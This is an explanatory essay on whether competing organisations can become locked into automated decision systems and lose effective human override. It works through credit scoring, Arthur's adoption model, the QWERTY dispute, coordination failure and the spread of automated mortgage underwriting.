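# Competitive lock-in of automated decision systems and the erosion of human override

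## Automated decisions and the human power to overrule them

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a case, or recommends one that people usually follow. Banks use such systems to choose whom to lend to, and insurers, employers and public agencies use them too. An organisation that installs one normally gives someone the authority to overrule it. American lenders have long experience with this arrangement. In 1997 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 1997), which supervises national banks, dated the first credit scoring models to more than fifty years before then.

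The question is whether competing organisations can hand decisions to software in a way they cannot later undo, and whether people who keep the right to overrule it lose the ability to use that right. People concerned with advanced AI ask this about much more than lending. Under the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, many small replacements of humans by AI could permanently deprive people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. Those who ask the question look to credit because lenders began handing decisions to software decades ago and left good records. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) explains that since 2018, American mortgage lenders that use automated underwriting have had to report both the software's recommendation and their own decision.

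### From application to score

Underwriting is deciding whether the risk of a loan is acceptable. For most of the twentieth century, people did this by reading files. In *Underwriting*, a Duke University memo on the history of mortgage lending, Zhao describes career underwriters who weighed the parts of a file against one another without following a fixed sequence of steps.

A scorecard replaces that reading with a total of points. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for bank examiners that dates from 2007, explains how to build one. A modeller takes a sample of past applications, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 applications that the bank refused. For mainstream borrowers, "badly" tends to mean a payment 90 days or more late, or a debt the bank has written off. The refused applicants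 never had the chance to repay, so the modeller has to assume how they would have behaved. Statistical analysis then picks out the characteristics that best separate good accounts from bad. Each characteristic is a question, such as how long the applicant has had credit. Each answer, called an attribute, earns points, and the points add up to the score.

The scorecard below is fictional, as are Ana and Ben. The bank has set its cutoff at 300, so it lends to applicants who reach that total and refuses the rest.

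| Characteristic | Ana | Points | Ben | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of oldest credit account | 6 years | 60 | 15 years | 90 |
| Late payments in the past two years | None | 130 | One, 60 days late | 50 |
| Share of card limits in use | 25% | 70 | 25% | 70 |
| New applications for credit in the past six months | Two | 50 | None | 80 |
| **Total** | | **310** | | **290** |

Ana gets the loan and Ben does not. Ben's one late payment put him 80 points behind Ana, and his long record and lack of recent applications made up only 60 of them. Under a scorecard, strength in one area can offset weakness in another. Before the 1990s, according to Zhao, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (the two government-backed companies that buy a large share of American mortgages) used "knock-out rules" instead. Under these rules, they would not buy a loan that broke even one limit, such as the maximum ratio of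 debt to income, whatever its other merits.

The total only ranks applicants. To turn a rank into a probability, the bank needs a record of how earlier borrowers with each score behaved. Its managers then choose a cutoff to meet a target for new accounts, tolerable losses or profit. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending*, a handbook for examiners, gives a hypothetical portfolio of 2,500 borrowers in which a cutoff of 200 on the bank's own scorecard admits 1,500 people, 5.7 per cent of whom fall behind at some point. Raising the cutoff to 220 would admit 1,000 people and lower the rate to 4.8 per cent. People at the bank still decide where to set the cutoff, but none of them has to look at Ben's application.

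Any such cutoff also shuts out people who would have repaid. Calvin Bradford, a fair-lending consultant, showed this with a deliberately extreme example in the San Francisco Fed's *Credit Scoring Overview* (2003), a collection of statements by interested parties. Out of 100,000 applicants, 30,000 score below 620, and 3,000 of those will default. A cutoff of 620 prevents every default and turns away 27,000 people who would have paid. In the same collection, Peter McCorkell, general counsel of Fair, Isaac and Company, the firm behind the FICO score, conceded that scoring makes such mistakes but argued that human judgement does worse. He said scoring cuts delinquency or raises acceptance by 20 to 30 per cent, a figure that deserves some caution because the firm sold scores. Bradford and McCorkell could both be right, since a scorecard may beat the average underwriter over thousands of cases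 and still be wrong about Ben in a way that anyone reading his file could notice. The main reason to keep a person who can overrule the scorecard is to catch such errors.

### The path of one mortgage application

Suppose Ben now wants a mortgage. He first talks to a loan officer, who checks his credit score and the income and savings he reports, suggests a type of loan, and may discourage him from going further. Bhutta and colleagues stress that the officer does not make the credit decision. But if Ben gives up at this point, he never files an application, so there is no refusal that anyone could later count or overrule.

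If Ben goes ahead, he hands over pay stubs, tax returns and bank statements, and the lender enters his details in an automated underwriting system (AUS), software that assesses the whole loan application and either recommends approval or refers it to a person. The most common AUS is Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter. A credit score covers only Ben's borrowing record, but Desktop Underwriter also considers his equity in the house, his debts relative to his income, his cash reserves and many other factors. Fannie Mae publishes the list of factors but not the algorithm. The recommendation depends on whether the risk is low enough and whether the programme accepts that kind of loan. "Approve/Eligible" means that the loan meets both conditions. "Refer with Caution" means that the risk is too high for Fannie Mae to buy the loan based on the software's assessment.

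An underwriter in a separate department of the lender then makes the final decision. Fannie Mae's *General Information on DU* (2021) requires the lender to use "prudent underwriting judgment" and to act on information that would justify a decision different from the recommendation. On paper, the underwriter may refuse an application with a favourable recommendation because the income failed verification or the appraisal was low, and may approve an application without one if Ben can explain the late payment.

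Suppose Ben's application comes back as Refer with Caution. Fannie Mae's *Refer with Caution Recommendations* (2023) tells the lender to check the data, correct and resubmit them if needed, and look for extenuating circumstances. If the result stands, the underwriter may assess the loan by hand, provided that Fannie Mae accepts manual underwriting for that type of loan. The lender may then sell it as manually underwritten.

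When the lender sells Ben's loan to Fannie Mae, its liability depends on how it approved the loan. The lender must promise that the loan meets Fannie Mae's rules, through what are called representations and warranties. If it breaks one of these promises, Fannie Mae can demand that it buy the loan back or cover the loss (Fannie Mae, *Enforcement Relief for Breaches of Certain Representations and Warranties*, 2025). If the final submission gets an Approve/Eligible result, the lender no longer has to promise that Ben is creditworthy or that the loan is eligible, provided that the data were complete and accurate and the lender met the attached conditions (Fannie Mae, *Limited Waiver and Enforcement Relief of Representations and Warranties*, 2026). Under Fannie Mae's *Selling Guide*, a loan that the underwriter approved by hand after a Refer with Caution gets no such waiver, even if errors in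 the credit report caused that result.

The lender's exposure generally ends once the borrower has made 36 monthly payments, with at most two 30 days late, none 60 days late and the last one on time, or once Fannie Mae has reviewed the whole file and accepted it. (Promises about misstatements and inaccurate data last for the life of the loan either way.) But if Ben stops paying in the second year, a lender that approved him by hand may have to defend its underwriter's opinion of him, whereas a lender with an Approve/Eligible result would mainly have to show that its data were accurate.

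A narrower rule explicitly covers overrides. When a lender uses an approved outside tool to calculate self-employment income, Fannie Mae gives up claims about the accuracy of that calculation only if the lender does not manually override the tool's output. Lenders may still override it at their own risk.

### Overrides and overlays

An override is a human decision that departs from the automated system's recommendation. If the bank in the scorecard example lent to Ben at 290, that would be a low-side override, because his score is below the cutoff. If it refused Ana at 310, perhaps because her employer had just closed, that would be a high-side override.

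An overlay is a lender's own fixed rule that is stricter than the automated system's standard. A lender might refuse everyone with a credit score below 640, including people whom Desktop Underwriter would pass. Bhutta and colleagues report that lenders add such rules even to loans that the government nominally guarantees, because they fear litigation or having to take the loans back. When an overlay stops an application, the lender has applied a second rule without anyone judging that applicant's case. Yet the data show a favourable recommendation followed by a denial, as they do after a high-side override or when an applicant's income fails verification. Counting disagreements between software and lender can therefore overstate how often people use their judgement to overrule the software.

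An override rate, the share of automated recommendations that people overrule, also means little without its denominator. The OCC's handbook has a sample tracking table covering 1,732 applicants. It gives no cutoff score for the table, but approvals drop sharply below 650. If 650 is the cutoff, the bank lent to 72 of the 572 applicants who scored below it. Those low-side overrides are 12.6 per cent of the applicants below the cutoff and 4.2 per cent of all applicants.

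### The right to overrule and the means to do it

Two hypothetical clerks, Carol and Dan, work for different lenders. Their job descriptions give them the same power to overrule the system when the facts warrant it. Carol has Ben's whole file, half an hour to read it, and a manager who will stand by a reasoned decision even if the loan later fails. Dan has the score, a one-line explanation and three minutes. He also knows that his manager reviews only overrides, so he will be blamed for a bad loan if he overruled the system to approve it, but nobody will be blamed if he followed the system's recommendation.

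Carol and Dan both have formal override, the right on paper to overrule the system. Only Carol has effective override, which also requires the information, time, skill and standing to use that right. An outsider could not see this difference in the rules the clerks work under. Their override rates would not reliably show it either, since a clerk who never overrules the system may agree with it every time or may have no practical way to disagree. A better test would be to give both clerks cases in which the recommendation is plainly wrong and see who corrects it.

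Statements in the San Francisco Fed collection suggest that some underwriters were in a position closer to Dan's. McCorkell recalled that, before scoring, an underwriter could disregard an entry in a credit report that the applicant disputed. With scoring, the number stays the same until the credit bureau changes its data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told lenders to ignore scores that rested on wrong data, but McCorkell thought some underwriters did not make the effort to document such cases for a possible buyer. Bradford added that a lender might worry about having to repurchase the loan. Neither of them measured this reluctance, but the fact that both an officer of the scoring company and one of its critics described it is some evidence that it existed.

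Bank supervisors also discourage overrides. The OCC listed "excessive overrides" among the improper uses of scoring models that its examiners had found, and the FDIC considers a high volume of them equivalent to having no cutoff. The supervisors have a serious reason, since discretion can hide discrimination. In 1999 the US Department of Justice settled a fair-lending case against Deposit Guaranty, a bank that used credit scores but let its lending officers override them freely. Paul Smith, a lawyer for the American Bankers Association, wrote in the San Francisco Fed collection that the violations lay in those overrides and not in the model. The successor bank restricted who could override a score and began reviewing each case. So a lender that gives every clerk Carol's freedom may treat some applicants worse, and some of the limits on Dan protect his applicants.

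### What can become hard to reverse

Lock-in occurs when each user of an arrangement would be worse off leaving on their own than staying, even if all might gain by leaving together. In lending, the word could refer to the choice of one supplier's model, the use of credit scoring at all, or the removal of the human decision. These are easy to confuse, and evidence that lenders cannot escape one of them is only weak evidence about the other two.

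FICO scores have had a rival since 2006, when the three national credit bureaus launched VantageScore. The new score originally ran from 501 to 990 and the usual FICO score from 300 to 850, so a bank that switched could not keep its old cutoff. The FDIC warned examiners that 660, a familiar marker of subprime lending, might not serve as one on the new scale. Difficulties like this could tie a bank to FICO as its supplier, but a bank that overcame them and switched would still score every applicant.

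Giving up scoring altogether is a much larger step. The lender would have to return to something like the file-reading that Zhao describes, and would lose the large savings in cost and time that the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) associates with scoring. Suppliers could enter and leave the market for decades without any lender giving up scoring.

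A lender can also score every applicant and leave the decision to a person. According to the OCC, some banks approve and reject applicants on scores alone, while most large retail lenders let software decide the high and low scores and send borderline cases to underwriters. The OCC also says that small banks with few applications tend to treat the score as one input to an underwriter's judgement. Such a bank might never manage to leave FICO and still have its staff decide each case, whereas a bank that changes suppliers every year might have no underwriter left who could assess a file. To restore the human decision, that second bank would need to hire and train people and then give them what Carol has.

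The argument about advanced AI depends on whether people keep the power to decide. Even if no rival ever dislodged FICO from the market for credit scores, people might have kept all of that power. The history of credit scoring would support the larger fear only if it included lenders that had removed the human decision-maker, or left someone in Dan's position, and then could not afford to go back because their competitors had not.

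## What lock-in means and how it is tested

A lender that cannot afford to go back because its competitors have not faces a problem that economists have studied in typewriters, car engines and video recorders. They wanted to know how a market where everyone chooses freely could settle on one technology and stay with it, even if another would have served people better. W. Brian Arthur, an economist then at Stanford, set out the best-known model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Four leading journals turned it down over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns*, before the *Economic Journal* published a version in 1989.

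### Arthur's model

Two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Nobody owns either technology or sets its price. People arrive one at a time, when their old equipment has just worn out, so they must choose A or B immediately, and they keep what they choose. Half of them (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. They arrive in random order.

What a person gets from a technology depends partly on taste and partly on how many people chose it earlier. Arthur was thinking mainly of learning: as more people use a technology, its makers find out how to improve it, and the next buyer gets a better version. Suppose that x people have already chosen A and y have chosen B. To a type-S person, A is worth a + gx and B is worth b + gy, where g is the gain from each earlier adopter and b is larger than a. This person will give up B and take A if

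a + gx > b + gy, which is the same as x − y > (b − a)/g.

Even people who prefer B adopt A once A's lead in adopters exceeds the strength of their preference divided by the benefit they gain from each additional adopter. Likewise, type-R people, who prefer A, switch to B once B's lead exceeds the strength of their preference for A divided by their own gain per adopter.

If the preference is worth 10 to both types and the gain per earlier adopter is 0.5, the critical lead is 10/0.5, or 20 adopters.

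| Lead of A over B | Advantage of A to type R | Advantage of A to type S | Choice of the next person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | −10 | Own favourite |
| 10 | 15 | −5 | Own favourite |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | R takes A, S is indifferent |
| 21 | 20.5 | 0.5 | A, whatever the type |
| 121 | 70.5 | 50.5 | A, whatever the type |

As long as neither technology is more than 20 ahead, everyone takes their own favourite, and the lead moves up or down by one at random, like a coin toss. Eventually a run of people with the same favourite puts one technology more than 20 ahead. With these numbers, that takes 441 choices on average. From then on, every newcomer chooses the leading technology, and the market has locked in.

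An observer who knew all the payoffs but not the order of arrival could predict that one technology would take the market, but not which one. The odds need not be even. If type-S people preferred B by only 5, A would need a lead of just over 10 to capture them, and it would win about two times in three. B would win the rest of the time, solely because of the order in which people happened to arrive.

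The table also shows why Arthur thought small taxes and subsidies would fail. When A has just reached a lead of 21, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to get type-S people to choose B again. A hundred adopters later, the payment has to exceed 50.5.

All of this depends on g being positive. If earlier adopters make no difference, each type keeps buying its favourite and the market splits roughly in half. If they make a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric companies run out of good sites for dams, people drift towards whichever option is behind, and both survive. Both can also survive if the benefits of learning run out before either has a decisive lead. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, credits Arthur with showing that the economists' view that markets choose the best technology holds only under certain conditions. Anyone who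 claims that organisations are locked into automated decisions likewise has to show that adoption by one organisation makes adoption more attractive to the next, by enough to outweigh the next organisation's reasons for doing otherwise.

### The typewriter keyboard

The model shows that lock-in can happen. For a real case, economists usually turned to the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985).

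In the 1860s Christopher Sholes built a typewriter whose metal typebars jammed when a typist struck keys in quick succession. He rearranged the alphabetical keys to reduce the jams, creating a layout that became QWERTY, and Remington took over production in 1873. At the start of the 1880s the United States probably had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rivals soon sold typewriters without typebars, which didn't need his layout. Some had an "Ideal" keyboard, whose ten-letter home row can spell more than 70 per cent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

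David traced this to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and which typists learned on Remington's keyboard. An office got more out of a typewriter if it could hire people who knew the layout, and people got more out of learning a layout if many offices had it, so each new user made QWERTY a slightly better choice for the next. Changing a machine's keyboard was becoming cheap while retraining a typist remained expensive, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Few employers would pay for retraining, because a typist could take the new skill to another firm. David concluded that competition had driven the industry "prematurely into standardization on the wrong system".

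His claim that it was the wrong system required a better alternative, and he proposed the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. He wrote that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the Dvorak layout's extra efficiency had made up for the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, replied that there was virtually no evidence for QWERTY's inferiority. Their later article in Reason, *Typing Errors* (1996), describes how they found a copy of the Navy report with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts after several libraries had failed to locate one. In the Navy's experiment, fourteen typists who retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute in 83 hours, while eighteen who took further training on QWERTY improved by only 28 per cent. But the report compared the Dvorak group's first and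 last tests, whereas for the QWERTY group it compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four. Using the average of the first four tests as the starting point by itself cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. The report also did not explain how the Navy had picked the typists. According to Earle Strong, a professor who later tested the keyboards himself, Lieutenant Commander Dvorak, who owned the patent, ran the experiment.

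Strong ran his own test for the General Services Administration, the US government's purchasing agency. Ten government typists trained on the new layout for four hours a day and needed well over 25 days to regain their old speed. They then continued training alongside ten QWERTY typists of similar skill, and the QWERTY group improved faster. The agency decided in 1956 to keep QWERTY (Library of Congress, 2023).

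This is good evidence that the government was right not to retrain its staff. It is weaker evidence about what a beginner should have learned, since a beginner has no old speed to recover. Take a small study at Western Electric in 1973, in which six typists were 2.6 per cent faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. If those hours all came out of paid work, an employer would need 4,000 hours of typing, or about two years of full-time work, to earn them back. A beginner would have had the same 2.6 per cent for nothing, provided there were Dvorak machines to work on. (Even that figure may be too generous to Dvorak, because nobody gave the six typists an equal amount of extra practice on QWERTY.)

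Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports from 1888 and 1889 of speed contests and demonstrations on many different machines. In one of them, Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which did not have a QWERTY keyboard. Liebowitz and Margolis took the reports to mean that QWERTY's rivals had a fair chance and lost. But if the layouts were about equally fast, a small early lead could easily have decided between them, much as Arthur's model predicts. The contests do make it unlikely that typists have lost much from QWERTY's success.

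Kay's *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011) used probability theory and electronic searches to examine the stories about QWERTY's origins, and strongly supported David and Arthur. The economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, however, looked for lock-in to inferior products in laboratory markets in 2009 and found no examples, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). I would be cautious about applying that result to typists, who had spent months learning a skill they could use on only one layout.

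### Three degrees of path dependence

The dispute was partly about what David and Arthur were claiming. A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on the order of early events as well as on the merits of the options. Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) divided such processes into three degrees, according to whether anyone made a mistake and whether anyone could have avoided it.

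First-degree path dependence does no harm. A man who parts his hair on the left one morning may do so for life and lose nothing by it. In second-degree path dependence, people later regret the choice, but they could not have known better when they made it. Third-degree path dependence requires an error that someone could have remedied. People knew, or could have found out, that another path was better and had a feasible way of taking it, but they did not take it.

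The contest between the VHS and Beta video formats could in principle have been any of these. If the formats were equally good and VHS won by luck, the case is first-degree. If Beta later turned out to have merits that no buyer could have foreseen, the case is second-degree. If most buyers preferred Beta at the time, and each bought VHS only because they did not know the others preferred Beta too, the case is third-degree.

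Only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, because a market fails when people could have made an improvement and did not. In a second-degree case, a government planner with the same information would have made the same mistake. Liebowitz and Margolis also count the effort of organising a change as a cost. If getting every owner of a video recorder to agree would cost more than the better format is worth, the market has not failed by their definition.

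Liebowitz and Margolis used this to attack an example of Arthur's in which the first adopter gets 10 from A and 4 from B, but B is better for everyone if more than 30 people adopt it. In Arthur's account, each person chooses A, and B never gets started. But if people know the payoffs and expect a large market, they can all choose B from the start. If nobody knows that B is better, the error is second-degree. A third-degree error requires somebody who knows that B is better and fails to profit from it. An owner of B, for instance, could pay the first adopters to join and recover the money from later ones, and could outbid an owner of A because B will eventually create more value.

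This reply is strong where both technologies have owners, but much weaker where an organisation is choosing between software and its own staff. A software company can offer low prices to its first customers in the hope of later profits, but nobody holds a patent on reading files by hand, so nobody has the same reason to subsidise it.

An organisation may be unable to leave an automated system even when there is no market failure. Managers who dismissed their human decision-makers in good faith, on the best evidence available at the time, made at worst a second-degree error, but they may still have no way to reverse it.

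### Why users may fail to switch together

The people in Arthur's model never change their minds, but real organisations can. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2006) distinguishes two obstacles to switching. A switching cost is what a user must spend or lose to change systems, such as the expense of retraining staff and converting records. A network effect makes a system more valuable to each user as others adopt it. Railways face both. A company that changes its track gauge has to rebuild its lines, and the encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* notes that a gauge is worth more to a railway if more of the connecting railways use it.

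Suppose switching to another system would be worth G to each user and cost C, and a user who switched alone would lose a further N because the others had not switched. A user gains by switching alone only if G is greater than C + N. If everyone switched together, each would gain as long as G is greater than C. When G is between C and C + N, no one switches, although everyone would be better off if they all did.

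*Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (Farrell and Saloner, 1985) shows that firms will not remain trapped in a standard when a better one is available, provided they meet the demanding conditions of identical preferences and complete information. With incomplete information, they can remain trapped.

An invented example with two firms shows why. Both use an old standard, which is worth 5 to each. If both switch to a new one, each gets 8. If only one switches, it gets 2 and the other gets 4. If the first firm knows that the second has the same payoffs, it can safely switch, because the second will prefer 8 to 4 and follow. But the first may suspect that the second is attached to the old standard and might keep it. If p is the chance that the second firm follows, the first expects 8p + 2(1 − p) from switching, which is more than 5 only if p is above one half. Two firms that each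 put the chance at 40 per cent will both wait, even if each would have followed the other.

Farrell and Klemperer describe how suppliers can profit from lock-in by offering bargains to win early customers, then raising prices once those customers find it costly to leave. Competition for early customers can return much of the later profit to them, so the arrangement is sometimes efficient. But they think incompatible products more often weaken competition, and that firms probably make their products incompatible too often. They add that lock-in is seldom absolute, because a large enough improvement or discount can still persuade customers to switch.

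### Superiority, legal compulsion and habit

An arrangement may last because it is better than the alternatives, not because people are unable to leave it. Sony had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years before RCA began selling VHS machines in 1977. RCA's machine recorded for four hours, long enough for a football game, and within months VHS was outselling Sony's Beta format. According to Liebowitz and Margolis, the two formats were closely matched in everything but recording time. On their account, Beta's early lead did not protect it, and VHS later dominated partly because it had a feature that buyers wanted.

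Legal compulsion is also different from lock-in. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Once enough of them happen to keep to one side, the rest do the same without a law requiring it. By contrast, a public agency that uses a risk score because a statute requires it might drop the score as soon as the statute is repealed, whatever other agencies do. If it would keep using the score even then, the statute was not the reason it kept using it.

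Habit is the easiest of these to mistake for lock-in. A manager who renews a software contract every year without looking at the alternatives might be able to save money by leaving tomorrow, without waiting for anyone else to switch. Good information could be enough to prompt the change. David denied that typists and their employers were prisoners of custom in this sense. A typist who stays with QWERTY because retraining would take a hundred hours is responding to a real obstacle, even if the skill feels like a habit.

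### Four tests on an invented case

Six insurers cover most of the homes in one region. Their adjusters used to visit each damaged house and decide what to pay, which took about two weeks. All six now use software that decides from photographs within a day. The managers of one insurer, Lakeside, would like adjusters to decide the large claims again.

Testing for lock-in starts with whether there was a workable alternative. The insurers had one, since adjusters processed claims for decades. If the number of claims had grown far beyond what any workforce could handle, the insurers would be using software out of necessity, and calling them locked in would be misleading.

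The next test is whether abstaining becomes more costly as others adopt. When only one insurer had the software, a two-week wait was normal and the other five lost few customers. Now insurance brokers send their clients to companies that pay within days, and Lakeside expects to lose $7 million of profit over five years if it alone slows down. If the loss were the same no matter how many rivals used the software, Lakeside might still have good reasons to keep it, but its rivals' choices would not be one of them.

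The third test is whether users would switch if they could all do so at once. Each insurer estimates that adjusters would save it $9 million over the five years, through fewer overpayments and lawsuits, and that rebuilding a team would cost $5 million. Lakeside would lose $3 million by going back alone, but each insurer would gain $4 million if all six went back together, so they are locked in. If adjusters saved only $4 million, the insurers would keep the software even if they could all move together, because it would be cheaper. The test leaves out homeowners whose claims the software wrongly refused, so an arrangement that suits every user can still be bad for the people it decides about.

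The last test is whether the capacity to go back survives. The estimate of $5 million assumes that Lakeside can rehire people who know the work. Five years later, most of them have retired, the local training course has closed, and rebuilding a team would cost $10 million. Each insurer would now lose $1 million even if all six went back together. The answer to the third test has changed from yes to no although the software has not improved, and an outsider who applied the test only then would conclude that the insurers preferred the software on its merits. To detect the loss of skill earlier, Lakeside could give its remaining staff a sample of large claims each month, without the software's recommendation, and check how well they decide them. Regular practice would also maintain their skill, and the cost of going back might stay closer to $5 million.

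## How credit scoring became standard in American lending

American lenders took about forty years to make credit scoring standard, and mortgage lenders adopted it late. Credit card issuers and car lenders had long scored their applicants, according to *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring*, a late-1990s interview in the trade newspaper American Banker. Mortgage lenders kept reading files by hand, then switched to scoring over two or three years. The Los Angeles Times' *Qualifying for Loan Could Get Bit Easier* (1997) describes scores as rare in home lending before 1994 and as the critical factor in many applications from about the start of 1996.

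### Custom scorecards and the price of judgement

Before scoring, credit managers at banks and department stores decided who could borrow. Josh Lauer, a media studies professor who wrote *Creditworthy*, a history of the subject, told Marketplace (*The history of credit score algorithms*, 2022) that these managers tried to judge whether an applicant was organised, mature and responsible. They might reject someone because of race, sex or suspected alcoholism.

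William Fair and Earl Isaac founded their firm in 1956 and designed scorecards for lenders. Demand for credit grew quickly over the following decades, and Lauer says it "just took too long" for a person to vet each application. Lenders therefore had a business reason to buy scorecards regardless of what their competitors did.

However, one lender's scorecard was of little use to another. A bank and a department store had different kinds of customers, so Fair, Isaac had to build a separate model for each. In terms of Arthur's model of competing technologies, later adopters probably gained little from each earlier one. Fair, Isaac's staff learned from experience, but building a scorecard for a store did not make the next bank's scorecard much better.

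Meanwhile, the credit bureaus were moving their records onto computers. Memory was scarce in the 1960s and 1970s, so the bureaus kept facts such as how many credit cards a person had and dropped remarks about how responsible the person seemed. Credit managers had used these remarks, many of them gossip or prejudice, to form their opinions, so a lender that wanted to return to the old method would have had less information in the files.

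### What the law did for scoring

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and in 1976 Congress added race, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. Regulation B, which implements the Act, divides all methods of judging applicants into credit scoring systems that are "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and everything else, which it calls judgmental.

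To qualify for the favoured class, a lender's system must meet four conditions. It must be based on data comparing creditworthy and uncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. It must be designed to evaluate creditworthiness for legitimate business interests, such as keeping down bad debts. Its developers must have used accepted statistical methods to build and validate it. Finally, the lender must revalidate it from time to time and adjust it if it no longer predicts well.

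The clearest practical difference is in how lenders may use age. A lender with a qualifying scorecard may award points for age directly, provided that it does not mark down applicants aged 62 or over for their age. An underwriter using judgement may consider age only to assess another element of creditworthiness, such as how long an applicant's salary will last before retirement. Qualifying does not protect a lender from a discrimination claim, and a scorecard may never use race or sex. Still, the regulation set out standards for a sound scoring system and had no comparable standards for underwriters who relied on experience.

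Bhide (2017) argues that American law played a large role by strongly encouraging lenders to rely on credit scores, which helped them turn loans into securities that investors would buy. The American market for such securities exceeds Europe's by trillions of dollars, a gap Bhide considers too large to explain by a general European dislike of market finance.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act was probably not the main cause, because mortgage lenders were also subject to it yet made little use of scores for nearly twenty years. Pressure over discrimination increased shortly before they changed. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, recall that research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston on racial discrimination in mortgage lending led to calls for more objective decisions. But civil rights concerns also worked against scoring, because critics feared that it would reject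 more minority applicants. Senator Carol Moseley Braun asked Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for written assurances that automated underwriting would benefit borrowers.

### A score that any lender could buy

In 1989 Fair, Isaac released a general-purpose score based on records that credit bureaus already held, so a lender could buy a score for each applicant without commissioning its own model. Lenders were slow to adopt it. Sally Taylor, then a product manager at the firm, told Marketplace that she spent many lunches explaining the idea to mortgage brokers and originators.

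General credit scores were useful for mortgages because they let a company that bought loans from hundreds of lenders compare all the borrowers on a single scale. Custom scorecards didn't allow this, since other companies couldn't interpret a total of 310 on one bank's private scorecard. As more lenders and buyers came to understand the general scale, the scores became more useful to each new company that used them.

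Freddie Mac was the first of the two big mortgage buyers to recognize the value of credit scores. In the early 1990s its researchers compared mortgage records with many facts about the borrowers, and in 1992 it published a study showing that general FICO scores predicted default well. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, told American Banker that the older guidelines contained "some real truth" but did not help underwriters notice when several modest risks added up to a serious one.

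### The decisions of 1995

Mortgage lenders had a staffing problem in the early 1990s. When interest rates fell in 1992 and 1993, homeowners rushed to refinance. Gates and colleagues write that borrowers struggled even to reach a lender by telephone and that approved loans took two months on average to close. Each refinancing boom forced lenders to hire underwriters they would not need later. Countrywide, a large lender, had already begun building its own underwriting software in 1991 because it could not find enough qualified underwriters. The developers wrote the rules by watching expert underwriters make decisions, and they aimed to handle more loans per employee.

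Freddie Mac tested its automated underwriting system, Loan Prospector, with a group of lenders in 1994 and released it in February 1995. American Banker's *Freddie Rolls Out High-Tech Underwriting System* lists nine lenders already using it, including Citicorp Mortgage. The associated appraisal and mortgage insurance services were optional. Fannie Mae released Desktop Underwriter the same year.

In July 1995 Freddie Mac asked lenders to add credit scores to their usual review of a borrower's history, including when they underwrote by hand, and to examine applicants with poor scores most rigorously. Fannie Mae followed with an eight-page letter to all its lenders. American Banker's *Fannie Makes a Commitment to Credit Scoring* reports that the letter gave guidelines on interpreting scores and on which strengths could offset a low one. Fannie Mae singled out loans with scores below 620, which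 typically made up about 1 per cent of a portfolio, and told lenders that loans with particularly low scores accounted for about half of all defaults.

Lenders worried most that Fannie Mae would score loans they had already sold and demand that they buy back the bad ones. James Johnson, its chairman, promised a convention of mortgage bankers that "we won't go back and second-guess loans you have already made". In the letter, Fannie Mae made clear that this restraint was temporary. During the transition, it would not challenge a lender over a loan solely because of a score. It would soon require names and Social Security numbers with every loan file so that it could obtain the scores itself, even if the lender had chosen not to look at them.

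Fannie Mae also warned lenders not to use it as a dumping ground for their riskiest loans. Suppose, for illustration, that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac each buy 100,000 loans, including 1,000 with very low scores, and that each has 400 defaults, half of them among the low-score loans. If Freddie Mac then refuses low-score loans and lenders sell them all to Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac's defaults fall to 200 and Fannie Mae's rise to 600. Ignoring scores now costs Fannie Mae more because its rival uses them, which is one sign of lock-in.

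### How much choice lenders had

Reports from around 1995 say that Freddie Mac had asked lenders to use credit scores, and American Banker wrote that Fannie Mae would "perhaps eventually" require them. Marketplace describes a firmer decision that year by both companies that every mortgage application would need a FICO score. The American Banker article still concluded that lenders "don't have any genuine alternatives", since Freddie Mac was already using scores to check the quality of the loans it bought. Lenders that sold to neither company could ignore both, but most could choose only when to start using scores.

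Lenders had more freedom over the underwriting software, and many hesitated to adopt it. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025, revised 2026) collects lenders' comments from trade journals. A Loan Prospector approval cost about $400 in November 1995. Flagstar Bank and InterFirst were among the first users, but a Flagstar representative complained of transaction, equipment and training costs, and one from InterFirst said in 1997, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective."

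The two buyers also refused to accept each other's software. A lender that wanted to compare their offers for a loan had to run the loan through both systems and pay both sets of fees. Most lenders picked one system. Fleet Mortgage said it started with Desktop Underwriter partly because it sold about 60 per cent of its business to Fannie Mae. *Mortgage Automation Threat* (Feldman, 1996), published in the Minneapolis Fed's magazine, warned that the two companies' technology could reduce competition.

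Lenders adopted the software quickly, according to the companies' annual reports, which Johnson and Tzur-Ilan compiled in an earlier version of their study, *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025).

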